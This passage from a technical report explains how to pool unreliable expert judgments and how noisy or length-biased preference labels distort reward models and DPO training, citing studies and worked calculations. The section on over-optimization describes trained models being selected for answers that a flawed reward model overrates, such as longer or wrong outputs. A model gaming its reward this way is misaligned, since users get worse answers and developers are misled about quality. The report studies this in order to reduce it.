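| Items on which five raters split 3–2 | 32% | 5% |

Both patterns match the accuracy that Jain and colleagues measured, but adding raters would help only in the first case. A developer can get some idea of which case applies by counting close votes, which doesn't require an answer key. If five raters rarely split 3–2 and a check against known answers still finds many errors, the raters are probably making the same mistakes.

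Real data probably contains both patterns. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of people judging whether photographs show the same unfamiliar face, found that pooling answers helped most on items where about 70 per cent of individual answers were right. This fits the arithmetic for independent errors, where taking the majority of five judgments adds about 14 percentage points if each is 70 per cent accurate, but only about four points at 55 per cent and five at 95 per cent.

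The 280 most doubtful sentences in Jain and colleagues' study may be another example. When raters saw the AI's search results and quotations, individual ratings were 75.1 per cent accurate and majority ratings 84.5 per cent. If the 80.6 per cent figure is correct, this gain is bigger than on the full set, perhaps because fewer of these sentences were so easy that everyone got them right.

The rule for ties probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "inaccurate", which is a mistake whenever the sentence is accurate. Six independent raters who are each right 75 per cent of the time will tie on about 13 per cent of sentences. If half the sentences had an even number of ratings and three-quarters of the tied sentences were accurate, the rule would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points compared with breaking ties by coin toss. An odd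 number of raters would prevent ties.

Mistakes in the answer key also make pooling look less useful. If the trained fact-checkers' verdicts were wrong on 5 per cent of sentences, independently of the raters' errors, the expected score for five raters would fall from 90 to 88 per cent. The key would have to be wrong on about 19 per cent of sentences to explain the whole gap. That many errors is unlikely, because Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate.

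### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority vote treats all raters as equally good, which can work well when they are. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2024) pooled people's answers to a standard intelligence test and scored each group as if it were one person. Small, homogeneous groups scored significantly higher than their most intelligent member. Scores rose quickly as groups grew, then levelled off. *Making better decisions in groups* cites similar evidence from experts, including studies in which the majority of several independent dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than the best single one.

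When raters differ a lot, a majority can do worse than its best member. Suppose Ann is right on 90 per cent of pairs, Ben on 80 per cent and Cal on 60 per cent, with independent errors. Their majority is right about 88 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only Ann. The usual solution is to weight each vote by the rater's accuracy, p:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ann's vote gets a weight of 2.20, Ben's 1.39 and Cal's 0.41. Ann outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always follows Ann. But two raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can overrule one who is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero.

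The developer doesn't know these accuracies without an answer key, but can estimate them from who agrees with whom. In this example, Ann and Ben agree on 74 per cent of pairs, Ann and Cal on 58 per cent, and Ben and Cal on 56 per cent. Two raters' agreement can't show which of them is better, but three raters' agreement can:

(2 × Ann's accuracy − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.58 − 1) / (2 × 0.56 − 1) = 0.64

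The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so Ann's accuracy is 90 per cent, provided she does better than chance. The same calculation works for Ben and Cal.

Real projects have many raters who each judge only some of the items. Dawid and Skene published the classic method for such data in 1979. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority choice as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional answer is "first" and when it is "second".
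3. Use these estimates to weight the votes and calculate a new probability for each answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Keeping separate error rates for each answer helps with pairwise comparisons. If a rater always picks the first output, their picks give no information about which output is better, so the method ends up giving those picks no weight.

The method fails when many raters share an error. Suppose two physicists judge carefully and are right 80 per cent of the time, while three others always choose the longer solution, which is better half the time. The longer solution wins every vote, so it is always the provisional answer. The three who judge by length match the provisional answers every time, while the careful physicists match them only half the time. The method therefore gives all the weight to those three, and its answers are right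 50 per cent of the time, however many times the loop is repeated.

A few golden questions would expose the mistake, because the three would get about half of them wrong. The method also needs enough judgments from each rater. On 20 pairs, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time could easily score 70 or 90 per cent. The method assumes, too, that a rater's skill is the same on every item, which is doubtful when one person judges questions on both surgery and neurology.

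### Asking raters what others will choose

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each rater chooses an answer and predicts what share of the other raters will choose it. The developer compares each answer's actual share of the votes with its average predicted share, then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got a larger share than predicted.

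The rule assumes that people who know the answer also know that it is easy to get wrong. For example, most people wrongly believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno. Someone who knows that it is east of Reno will often expect to be in the minority, while those who get it wrong have less reason to expect disagreement.

Suppose that in the ball problem, 60 per cent of physicists choose the flawed solution B because it is better explained. If B had been correct as well as better explained, 90 per cent would have chosen it. The physicists know these two percentages and initially think the two solutions are equally likely to be right. Those who choose A are then 80 per cent sure that A is right, and those who choose B are 60 per cent sure that B is.

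| | Share of physicists | Prediction for B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 40% | 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 90 = 66% |
| Chose B | 60% | 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 90 = 78% |

The average prediction is that 73 per cent will choose B, but only 60 per cent do. B is therefore less popular than predicted, and the rule picks A. If B had been correct, 90 per cent would have chosen it and the average prediction would have been about 77 per cent, so the rule would have picked B.

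The proof in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) works the same way. Each prediction is a mixture of the vote shares that would occur if A were right and if B were right, so the average prediction lies between them. The actual share is one of those two values. As long as each solution gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, comparing the actual share with the average prediction shows which solution is right.

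According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. At that rate, if a majority vote got 20 questions in 100 wrong, the rule would get about 16 wrong. The rule also works on a single question, as Prelec and colleagues point out, whereas Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate raters' reliability from many questions.

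But the rule fails if the people who are right don't realise that others will be wrong. Suppose the physicists who choose A think the wrong fraction is easy to spot and expect only 10 per cent to choose B. The average prediction for B falls to 51 per cent, which is less than the 60 per cent who choose it, so the rule picks the flawed solution. The rule also can't help if every physicist believes that two-fifths applies to all balls, because they all choose B and expect everyone else to do the same, so the vote matches their predictions.

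*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that most tests of the method have asked about facts, and few about future events. That matters for tasks such as guessing which research idea will work, where there may be no informed minority. The original rule also assumes that people answer honestly. A rater who wants B to win could choose B and deliberately predict that few others will.

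For rankings, the second question quickly becomes impractical. Five outputs can be ranked in 120 ways, and the original rule would require people to predict what share of others will choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore limits the second question to which output others will put first, or what order they will choose.

### Why it is easier to rank than to label

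*JudgmentBench* shows that a pooled ranking can be much more reliable than the judgments behind it. The output intended to be better won only 66.9 per cent of single comparisons. The researchers pooled all the comparisons for each task, about 51 on average, and used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the three quality levels. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order.

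This figure is a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random rankings. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. If 25 of the 30 tasks had been ranked perfectly and the other five had one such swap each, the average would have been 0.92. The pooled votes put "good" above "intermediate" in 28 tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 25, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 29. Ranking ten systems of similar quality would be much harder.

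The result is close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task, and a majority of 17 independent voters who are each right 66.9 per cent of the time would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The pooled votes put 82 of the 90 pairs (91 per cent) in the intended order. Two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 55.7 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

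The lawyers' errors were nearly independent, perhaps because the lawyers rarely read the same outputs. Claude had written 50 versions at each level for every task, and each lawyer saw a random one. A persuasive mistake in one "good" memo could mislead only the few lawyers who saw that memo. Jain and colleagues' raters all judged the same sentences, so a misleading sentence could fool most of them.

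This is a large part of why ranking systems is easier than labelling individual pairs. Votes on which system writes better memos can be spread over many memos, so mistakes about particular ones tend to cancel out. Labelling one pair correctly means asking every expert about the same two memos, so anything misleading about them can affect every vote.

The number of votes matters too. The three lawyers with up to three years' experience chose the higher level in 74.6 per cent of comparisons, but their pooled rankings correlated at only 0.571 with the intended order, because they cast so few votes on each task.

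Spreading votes over many outputs doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. When the researchers reversed the lengths, the "excellent" outputs won only 43.7 per cent of comparisons. If that rate applied to every pair, a majority of 101 lawyers would prefer the "excellent" output only about 10 per cent of the time. Pooling rubric scores also helped little. The scores' rankings had an average correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, and the researchers warn that more scores will not help if the rubric rewards something other than the intended quality.

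### Accurate rankings from weak judges

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested pooled rankings on five benchmarks with answer keys, including GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked between 10 and 27 AI systems on each benchmark. The judges were AI models, not people. A judge saw two systems' answers to the same question, without the answer key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt combined the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model and compared it with the systems' true accuracy.

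The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. On four of the five benchmarks, its rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy rankings, and it put only 6 to 9 per cent of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. Yet in about 58 per cent of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness.

To see how a ranking can survive this, suppose system X answers 60 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and system Y 50 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 300 questions and both wrong on 200. X alone is right on 300 and Y alone on 200. If the judge tosses a coin when the answers are equally correct and is right 70 per cent of the time otherwise, the expected votes are:

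X: 250 + 0.70 × 300 + 0.30 × 200 = 520

Y: 250 + 0.70 × 200 + 0.30 × 300 = 480

The 500 coin tosses make X's lead less certain, but they don't favour Y. X would come out ahead about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent if the developer could discard those comparisons. Remeli and Hardt saw a similar improvement on GSM8K: when they kept only the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right, the share of pairs of systems ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4 to 3.4 per cent.

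But a preference for Y's style could reverse the ranking. If Y won 54 per cent of the comparisons in which the answers were equally correct, the two systems would tie at 500 votes each. If Y won more than that, it would rank first despite being less accurate.

In the experiment, style happened to favour the more accurate systems. Some systems continued past their final answer, repeating a sentence or generating new questions, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. Less accurate systems tended to do this more, and judges were less likely to choose answers with an echo. In one test, another OpenAI model, o3, compared pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect. It chose answer A 65 per cent of the time when neither answer had an echo. Adding an echo to A cut this to 29 per cent, and adding one to B raised it to 81 per cent. When only one answer was correct, an echo made no clear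 difference.

This helps explain the high correlations, but it also limits how far they apply. If the systems all stop cleanly, a judge has to rely on some other difference, which may not correlate with accuracy. Remeli and Hardt also did not test systems trained to win comparisons. Their systems varied widely in ability, and they dropped some so that no two were within one percentage point in accuracy. On GSM8K, putting the dropped systems back made the ranking only slightly worse.

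The results were weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which gpt-oss-20b itself scored only 4.9 per cent. Remeli and Hardt measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.56, so 12 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order. With Microsoft's phi-4 as the judge, tau was 0.16, so 23 pairs were in the wrong order, not much better than a random ranking.

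Even so, comparing answers usually worked better for weak judges than marking them one at a time. When the judges marked each SimpleQA answer as correct or incorrect, gpt-oss-20b's tau fell to 0.24 and phi-4's to −0.48. Google's gemma-3-27b-it was an exception, with a tau of 0.67 from marking and 0.24 from comparing. It marked 91 per cent of attempted answers as correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate systems.

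Human experts might do better than these judges because they can work through a problem, or worse because they tire and are drawn to good charts. We can't tell which from the study. A ranking is also only relative, whoever the judge is, so one system would still come first even if they all wrongly used two-fifths for the hollow ball.

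## What happens to a model trained on unreliable comparisons?

A developer who trains a model on expert comparisons rarely knows which labels are wrong, and standard training methods treat every label as correct. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors favour a particular kind of output.

### Random errors

Suppose each label has the same probability, ε (epsilon), of pointing to the wrong output, whatever the two outputs contain. If careful raters would prefer output A with probability p, the share of labels that favour A is:

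observed preference = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Careful physicists always choose the correct solution to the ball problem, so p is 1. If ε is 0.33, about the rate at which the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* departed from the intended order, the correct solution gets 67 per cent of the labels. The better output still gets most of the labels as long as ε is below 0.5.

But the lead is smaller, so the developer needs more labels to detect it. At ε = 0.33, the correct solution's lead over an even split shrinks from 50 percentage points to 17, which is 1 − 2ε = 0.34 times its original size. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller lead equally well takes 1 / 0.34² ≈ 9 times as many labels.

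Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. With n labels and d adjustable numbers in the model, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of the order of:

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

To keep this shortfall constant as ε rises, n has to grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)²:

| Accuracy of each label | ε | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
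|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 8.7 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 100 |

On these figures, a developer could save money by paying experts to work carefully. The earlier physicist is right 60 per cent of the time after a one-minute skim and 90 per cent after five minutes' work. At $100 an hour, matching one perfect label takes 25 minutes of skimming, which costs $42, but only about eight minutes of careful work, which costs $13.

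If errors are random, a developer also needs fewer judgments when each one covers a new pair than when several are pooled on each pair. At 67 per cent accuracy, matching one perfect label takes 8.7 single judgments on different pairs, or 12.5 judgments if the developer takes the majority of three on each pair.

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which measures how badly the model's preferences fit a label:

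corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss that the correct labels would have produced. The method assumes that the developer knows ε and that ε is the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by testing different values on data held back from training.

### Errors that favour length

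Now suppose that raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one correct output, and choose the longer output whenever the shorter one is right. The correct output is the longer one in 670 pairs and the shorter one in 330. The table compares these raters with others who make the same number of errors at random.

| | Right when the correct output is longer | Right when the correct output is shorter | Total right |
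|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 449 of 670 | 221 of 330 | 670 |
| Errors that favour length | 670 of 670 | 0 of 330 | 670 |

Both groups are 67 per cent accurate. When errors are random, correct outputs win equally often whether they are long or short, so training on those labels does not push a reward model to favour length. The other group always picks the longer output. A reward model that scores outputs by length alone fits that group's labels perfectly, and adding more labels of the same kind would not correct it.

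Real raters would be less extreme. Suppose they are right 90 per cent of the time when the correct output is longer and 20 per cent of the time when it is shorter, which again makes them 67 per cent accurate overall. If a reward model gives C points for being correct and L points for being longer, the Bradley-Terry formula requires:

C + L = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

C − L = ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39

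So C is 0.41 and L is 1.79. The reward model rewards correctness, but it rewards length more than four times as much, and it scores a long wrong output 1.39 higher than a short correct one. More labels would only make the estimates of C and L more precise.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a milder form of this pattern with everyday requests. Their raters, recruited through Mechanical Turk, preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew 16 answers from a model and kept the one a reward model scored highest, average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text may have been useful, because the requests were mostly open-ended.

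Correcting for random label flips doesn't solve the problem of systematic errors, and may make it worse. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels at random in one test and, in another, flipped them according to length to create a false preference for shorter answers. It then measured how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. Once the length-based flips reached 20 per cent, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Accuracy declined more gradually with the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could be overturned by a small change to the model.

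Real errors are probably a mix of both kinds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters usually disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, so even errors that don't favour length are unlikely to be spread evenly across requests.

### When a model seeks out high scores

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still be a poor guide for training, because training favours the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but, because of labelling errors, scores higher than any correct answer. A developer who draws one answer gets a bad one 1 per cent of the time. If the developer draws 16 and keeps the highest-scoring one, that rises to 15 per cent, and with 1,024 draws a bad answer is almost certain. Quality can therefore rise at first, as the reward model filters out ordinary mistakes, and then fall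 as stronger selection favours the answers that the model overrates, a pattern called over-optimization.

Dubois and colleagues tested how different rates of random labelling error affect a reward model's choices. They built 13 simulated raters from OpenAI models, flipped 0, 17.5, 25 or 35 per cent of their labels, and trained a reward model on each set. They then used each reward model to choose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. Without flips, the quality of the chosen answers kept rising as the samples grew. The lowest error rate at which quality eventually fell was 25 per cent.

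The researchers added the flips because they had seen over-optimization with labels from real people but not with labels from a single GPT-4 judge, which was much more consistent. They also had people compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on noisy simulated labels won 43 per cent of the time, about the same as before training (44 per cent). A model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels won 50 per cent, and one trained on people's labels won 55 per cent. People's labels gave the best result despite being inconsistent, perhaps because people also judged the final answers.

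Later experiments don't suggest that 25 per cent is a general threshold. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 84.3 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of how well they rank pairs, after training on the original labels. They scored 80.4 per cent when a quarter of the labels were replaced at random and 75.7 per cent when half were. A random label is still correct about half the time, so replacing half of the labels harms training roughly as much as flipping a quarter.

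Unreliable comparisons can affect the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores more than the order of the scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected outputs in some of Anthropic's preference data. Swapping 16 per cent of pairs halved the average gap for one reward model, and swapping 33 per cent halved it for a larger one. The formula for random errors gives a similar figure. If careful raters prefer an output 90 per cent of the time, flipping 19 per cent of labels halves the Bradley-Terry gap from 2.20 to 1.10.

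The researchers also swapped half of the labels, which left nothing to learn about which output was better. A model trained on these labels still tended to give longer outputs higher scores. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. Random errors can therefore make a reward model more dependent on length even if the raters don't prefer longer outputs.

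### When a small model does the judging

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when the people training a model struggle to do the task themselves. They used small AI models in place of those people. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, database queries from the BIRD benchmark, and everyday instructions, some of them unsafe. A computer can check answers to the first two, so they could measure accuracy directly.

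A small model, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, wrote example answers, many of them wrong. The researchers trained a larger model, with 7 or 70 billion parameters, to imitate those examples. The small model then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices as labels for several rounds of DPO.

After the first stage, the larger model did better than the small model that had taught it. But it had also learned some of the small model's mistakes, and it did much worse than an identical model trained on correct examples. DPO should have narrowed this gap, but it produced little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

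To test whether the comparisons were the cause, Ye and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment, this time using the answer key to label the better answer in every pair. DPO then improved the model, even when it started from the same flawed examples.

Much of the difficulty comes from a setting called β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps a model near its starting point. With perfect comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the model change more. With the small model's comparisons, a low β led to over-optimization, and only a suitably high one produced any improvement. But a model that has learned many wrong answers needs to change a lot, and a β high enough to protect it from bad labels also stopped it from correcting those answers.

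### Using comparisons to correct the examples

Ye and colleagues' alternative is to use the comparisons to improve the example answers and leave DPO out. They call it iterative label refinement. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing one.
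4. Replace the existing answer if the rater prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the examples.
5. Train a fresh model on the updated examples.

Splitting the data matters because a model that has seen an example may repeat its mistake. If the rater prefers more new answers than the limit allows, the method keeps the replacements the rater was most confident about.

Replacing existing answers with new ones that a rater prefers can increase the number of correct examples, even if the rater is mediocre. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 examples are correct. In 100 cases, the existing answer is wrong and the new one is right, and in another 100 the existing answer is right and the new one is wrong. A rater who is right 67 per cent of the time makes 67 good replacements and 33 bad ones, which raises the number of correct examples to 434. A rater who guesses would leave it at about 400.

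A wrong choice also does less lasting damage than in DPO. It puts one bad answer in the data, which a later round may replace, and the next model is trained afresh, so it doesn't carry over the previous model's errors. The model can therefore change a lot without needing the high β that limited change under DPO.

The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The gains were modest, and with the smaller models on GSM8K, both methods scored between roughly 35 and 39 per cent. Replacing examples without asking a rater made the model worse, so the comparisons were necessary. With perfect comparisons, the corrected examples became about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes more accurate.

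### People with a minute to decide

Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with online workers, using everyday instructions. The workers wrote 1,000 example answers, spending one to two minutes on each. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, but described an unmapped wood instead.

Other comparisons took 30 seconds to a minute each. Workers made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, and the researchers used attention checks to screen the workers. In both rounds, for more than 20 per cent of questions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's new answer was better than the human one. The person who compared the two explanations of a random forest chose the model's, which was correct.

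GPT-4o judged the resulting models. Correcting the examples produced steady gains over both rounds. DPO with a low β improved quickly and then stalled, while DPO with a high β improved slowly. All the models scored between roughly 40 and 50 per cent, so these differences were also modest.

The workers were not experts, and the time limit was a substitute for real difficulty. The results most resembled the simulation with poor examples and reliable comparisons, so Ye and colleagues suspect that the workers could compare these answers fairly well even in a hurry. The study supports using comparisons to correct for poor examples, but it doesn't show what would happen if experts regularly chose the wrong legal memo or proof. It also tested only DPO, so training with a separate reward model might give different results.

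### Estimating which raters to trust

Another approach is to keep the training method but give less weight to doubtful labels. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) adapt Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' accuracy, allowing ties as a third answer. After inferring the best label for each pair, they give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

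When five equally reliable raters judge a pair, the setting the researchers used for DPO gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.51. Ordinary DPO would weight both the same. The method also classed more pairs as ties and left them out of training. In MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including some experts, the share of ties rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

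For one model trained on MultiPref, the weighting raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7 per cent with ordinary DPO to 46.6 per cent. For another, it lowered the win rate from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The biggest gain was with SimPO, another training method, on a different dataset, where the win rate rose from 6.1 to 26.1 per cent. But the same model had scored 36.9 per cent before this training, so training still made it worse, though less so with the weighting.

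Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a true preference, which is reasonable for a task with a right answer. Their method, like Dawid and Skene's, also assumes that raters err independently, so it can wrongly rate them as reliable when they agree only because they share a preference for longer outputs.

### Estimating which labels to trust

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a method can't compare raters. Two methods from 2026 instead use the model being trained as evidence. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) measures how strongly the partly trained model favours the chosen output. If the model clearly favours that output, the method mostly trains on the label as usual. If the model clearly favours the other output, the method mostly trains on the opposite label, and if the preference is weak, it treats the pair more like a tie. Across 57 combinations of model,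 training data and benchmark, its models won an average of 60.5 per cent of comparisons with models trained by ordinary DPO. The next-best method averaged 55.5 per cent.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

probability of the recorded label = w × (probability that it is right) + (1 − w) × (probability that it is wrong)

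Here the two probabilities come from the model's own preferences. A weight of 1 means the label counts fully, 0.5 means it has no effect, and 0 means the method reverses it. Labels that match the model's preferences, or conflict with them only mildly, keep a weight of 1.

The researchers randomly flipped labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. The table shows how often another AI model picked this model's answers over those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50 per cent means the two models' answers were equally good.

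| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, with ε known | Cho and colleagues' method | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO got steadily worse, while the two new methods held up well. But neither was good at finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues' method lowered the weight of only 30 to 31 per cent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the others. Cho and colleagues' corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict, yet their method did just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, so part of their advantage may come from training less forcefully on all the labels.

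There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one label. Suppose a method knows exactly how strongly careful raters prefer one output, and has to decide whether a label is faithful or reversed when both are equally likely. Luo and colleagues prove that its lowest possible error rate is:

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Here |d| is the size of the Bradley-Terry gap. If careful raters choose the better output 75 per cent of the time, even the best method mispredicts a quarter of their labels, falling to a tenth if they choose it 90 per cent of the time.

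Systematic errors are harder still to correct, because the model learns them before it starts checking labels. In the earlier example, a reward model scored a long wrong output 1.39 higher than a short correct one. It would contradict the 20 per cent of labels that correctly favoured the shorter output, and a method that relied on the model could reduce the weight of those labels or reverse them. Luo and colleagues' proof requires the initial model to point in roughly the right direction, and they note that errors tied to a feature of the outputs can prevent this. When they simulated such errors, their method reduced the error in the model's direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on correct labels.

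### Outside evidence about reliability

Information from outside the labels could help break this circle. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater is likely to judge a question. For example, a developer could give a physicist's label more weight on the ball problem than on a question about surgery. In a test with unreliable raters, the adjustment produced reward models that rewarded factual accuracy more.

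The evidence for more general signals is weaker. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten signals, including raters' English proficiency, fatigue and consistency, on six preference datasets. Weighting comparisons by these signals never meaningfully improved predictions, and on two datasets even the best signal made them worse. All six datasets concerned subjective preferences, so knowledge of the subject could matter more when there is a right answer.

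A developer can also weight training pairs by the confidence of a weak language model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a model trained this way with 20 per cent of the human labels did better than one trained by ordinary DPO with all of them. This method needs fewer human labels, but if the weak model is confident that longer outputs are better, the weighting will reinforce that error.

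### Answers that a computer can check

When a computer can check the answers, the developer can build training pairs without a rater. In Ye and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, training on such pairs with DPO improved a model that the small model's comparisons had barely helped.

Automatic checks can also be systematically wrong. A solution to the ball problem may reach 3.4 metres per second through two mistakes that cancel out, and a check of the final number would reward it. Training on easy tests can likewise produce programs that pass those tests and fail on harder inputs, as Wen and colleagues found. For many tasks with a right answer, a computer can check only part of the work:

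| Task | What a computer can check | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problem | The final number | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover the likely faults |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Every step, once it is in a formal language | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |
| Legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the conclusion |
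| Cancer treatment | Whether the drug is approved for the mutation | Whether it suits this patient |
| Data analysis | Whether the code reproduces the figures | Whether the method suits the data |

For other tasks, the right answer can be checked, but the developer may need the label months before the result arrives. For example, an experiment can show which of two research ideas works better, and a biopsy may settle a diagnosis. If the developer keeps the experts' original choices, it can measure their accuracy once the results are in.

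If no such result will ever arrive, a developer can pay specialists to determine carefully which output is correct in a small sample of pairs. The sample should include some pairs where the correct output is longer and some where it is shorter. With 50 of each, raters whose errors are random would be right on about 33 or 34 pairs in both groups. The raters in the length example would be right on about 45 in one group and 10 in the other, even though their accuracy across the full dataset is also 67 per cent.
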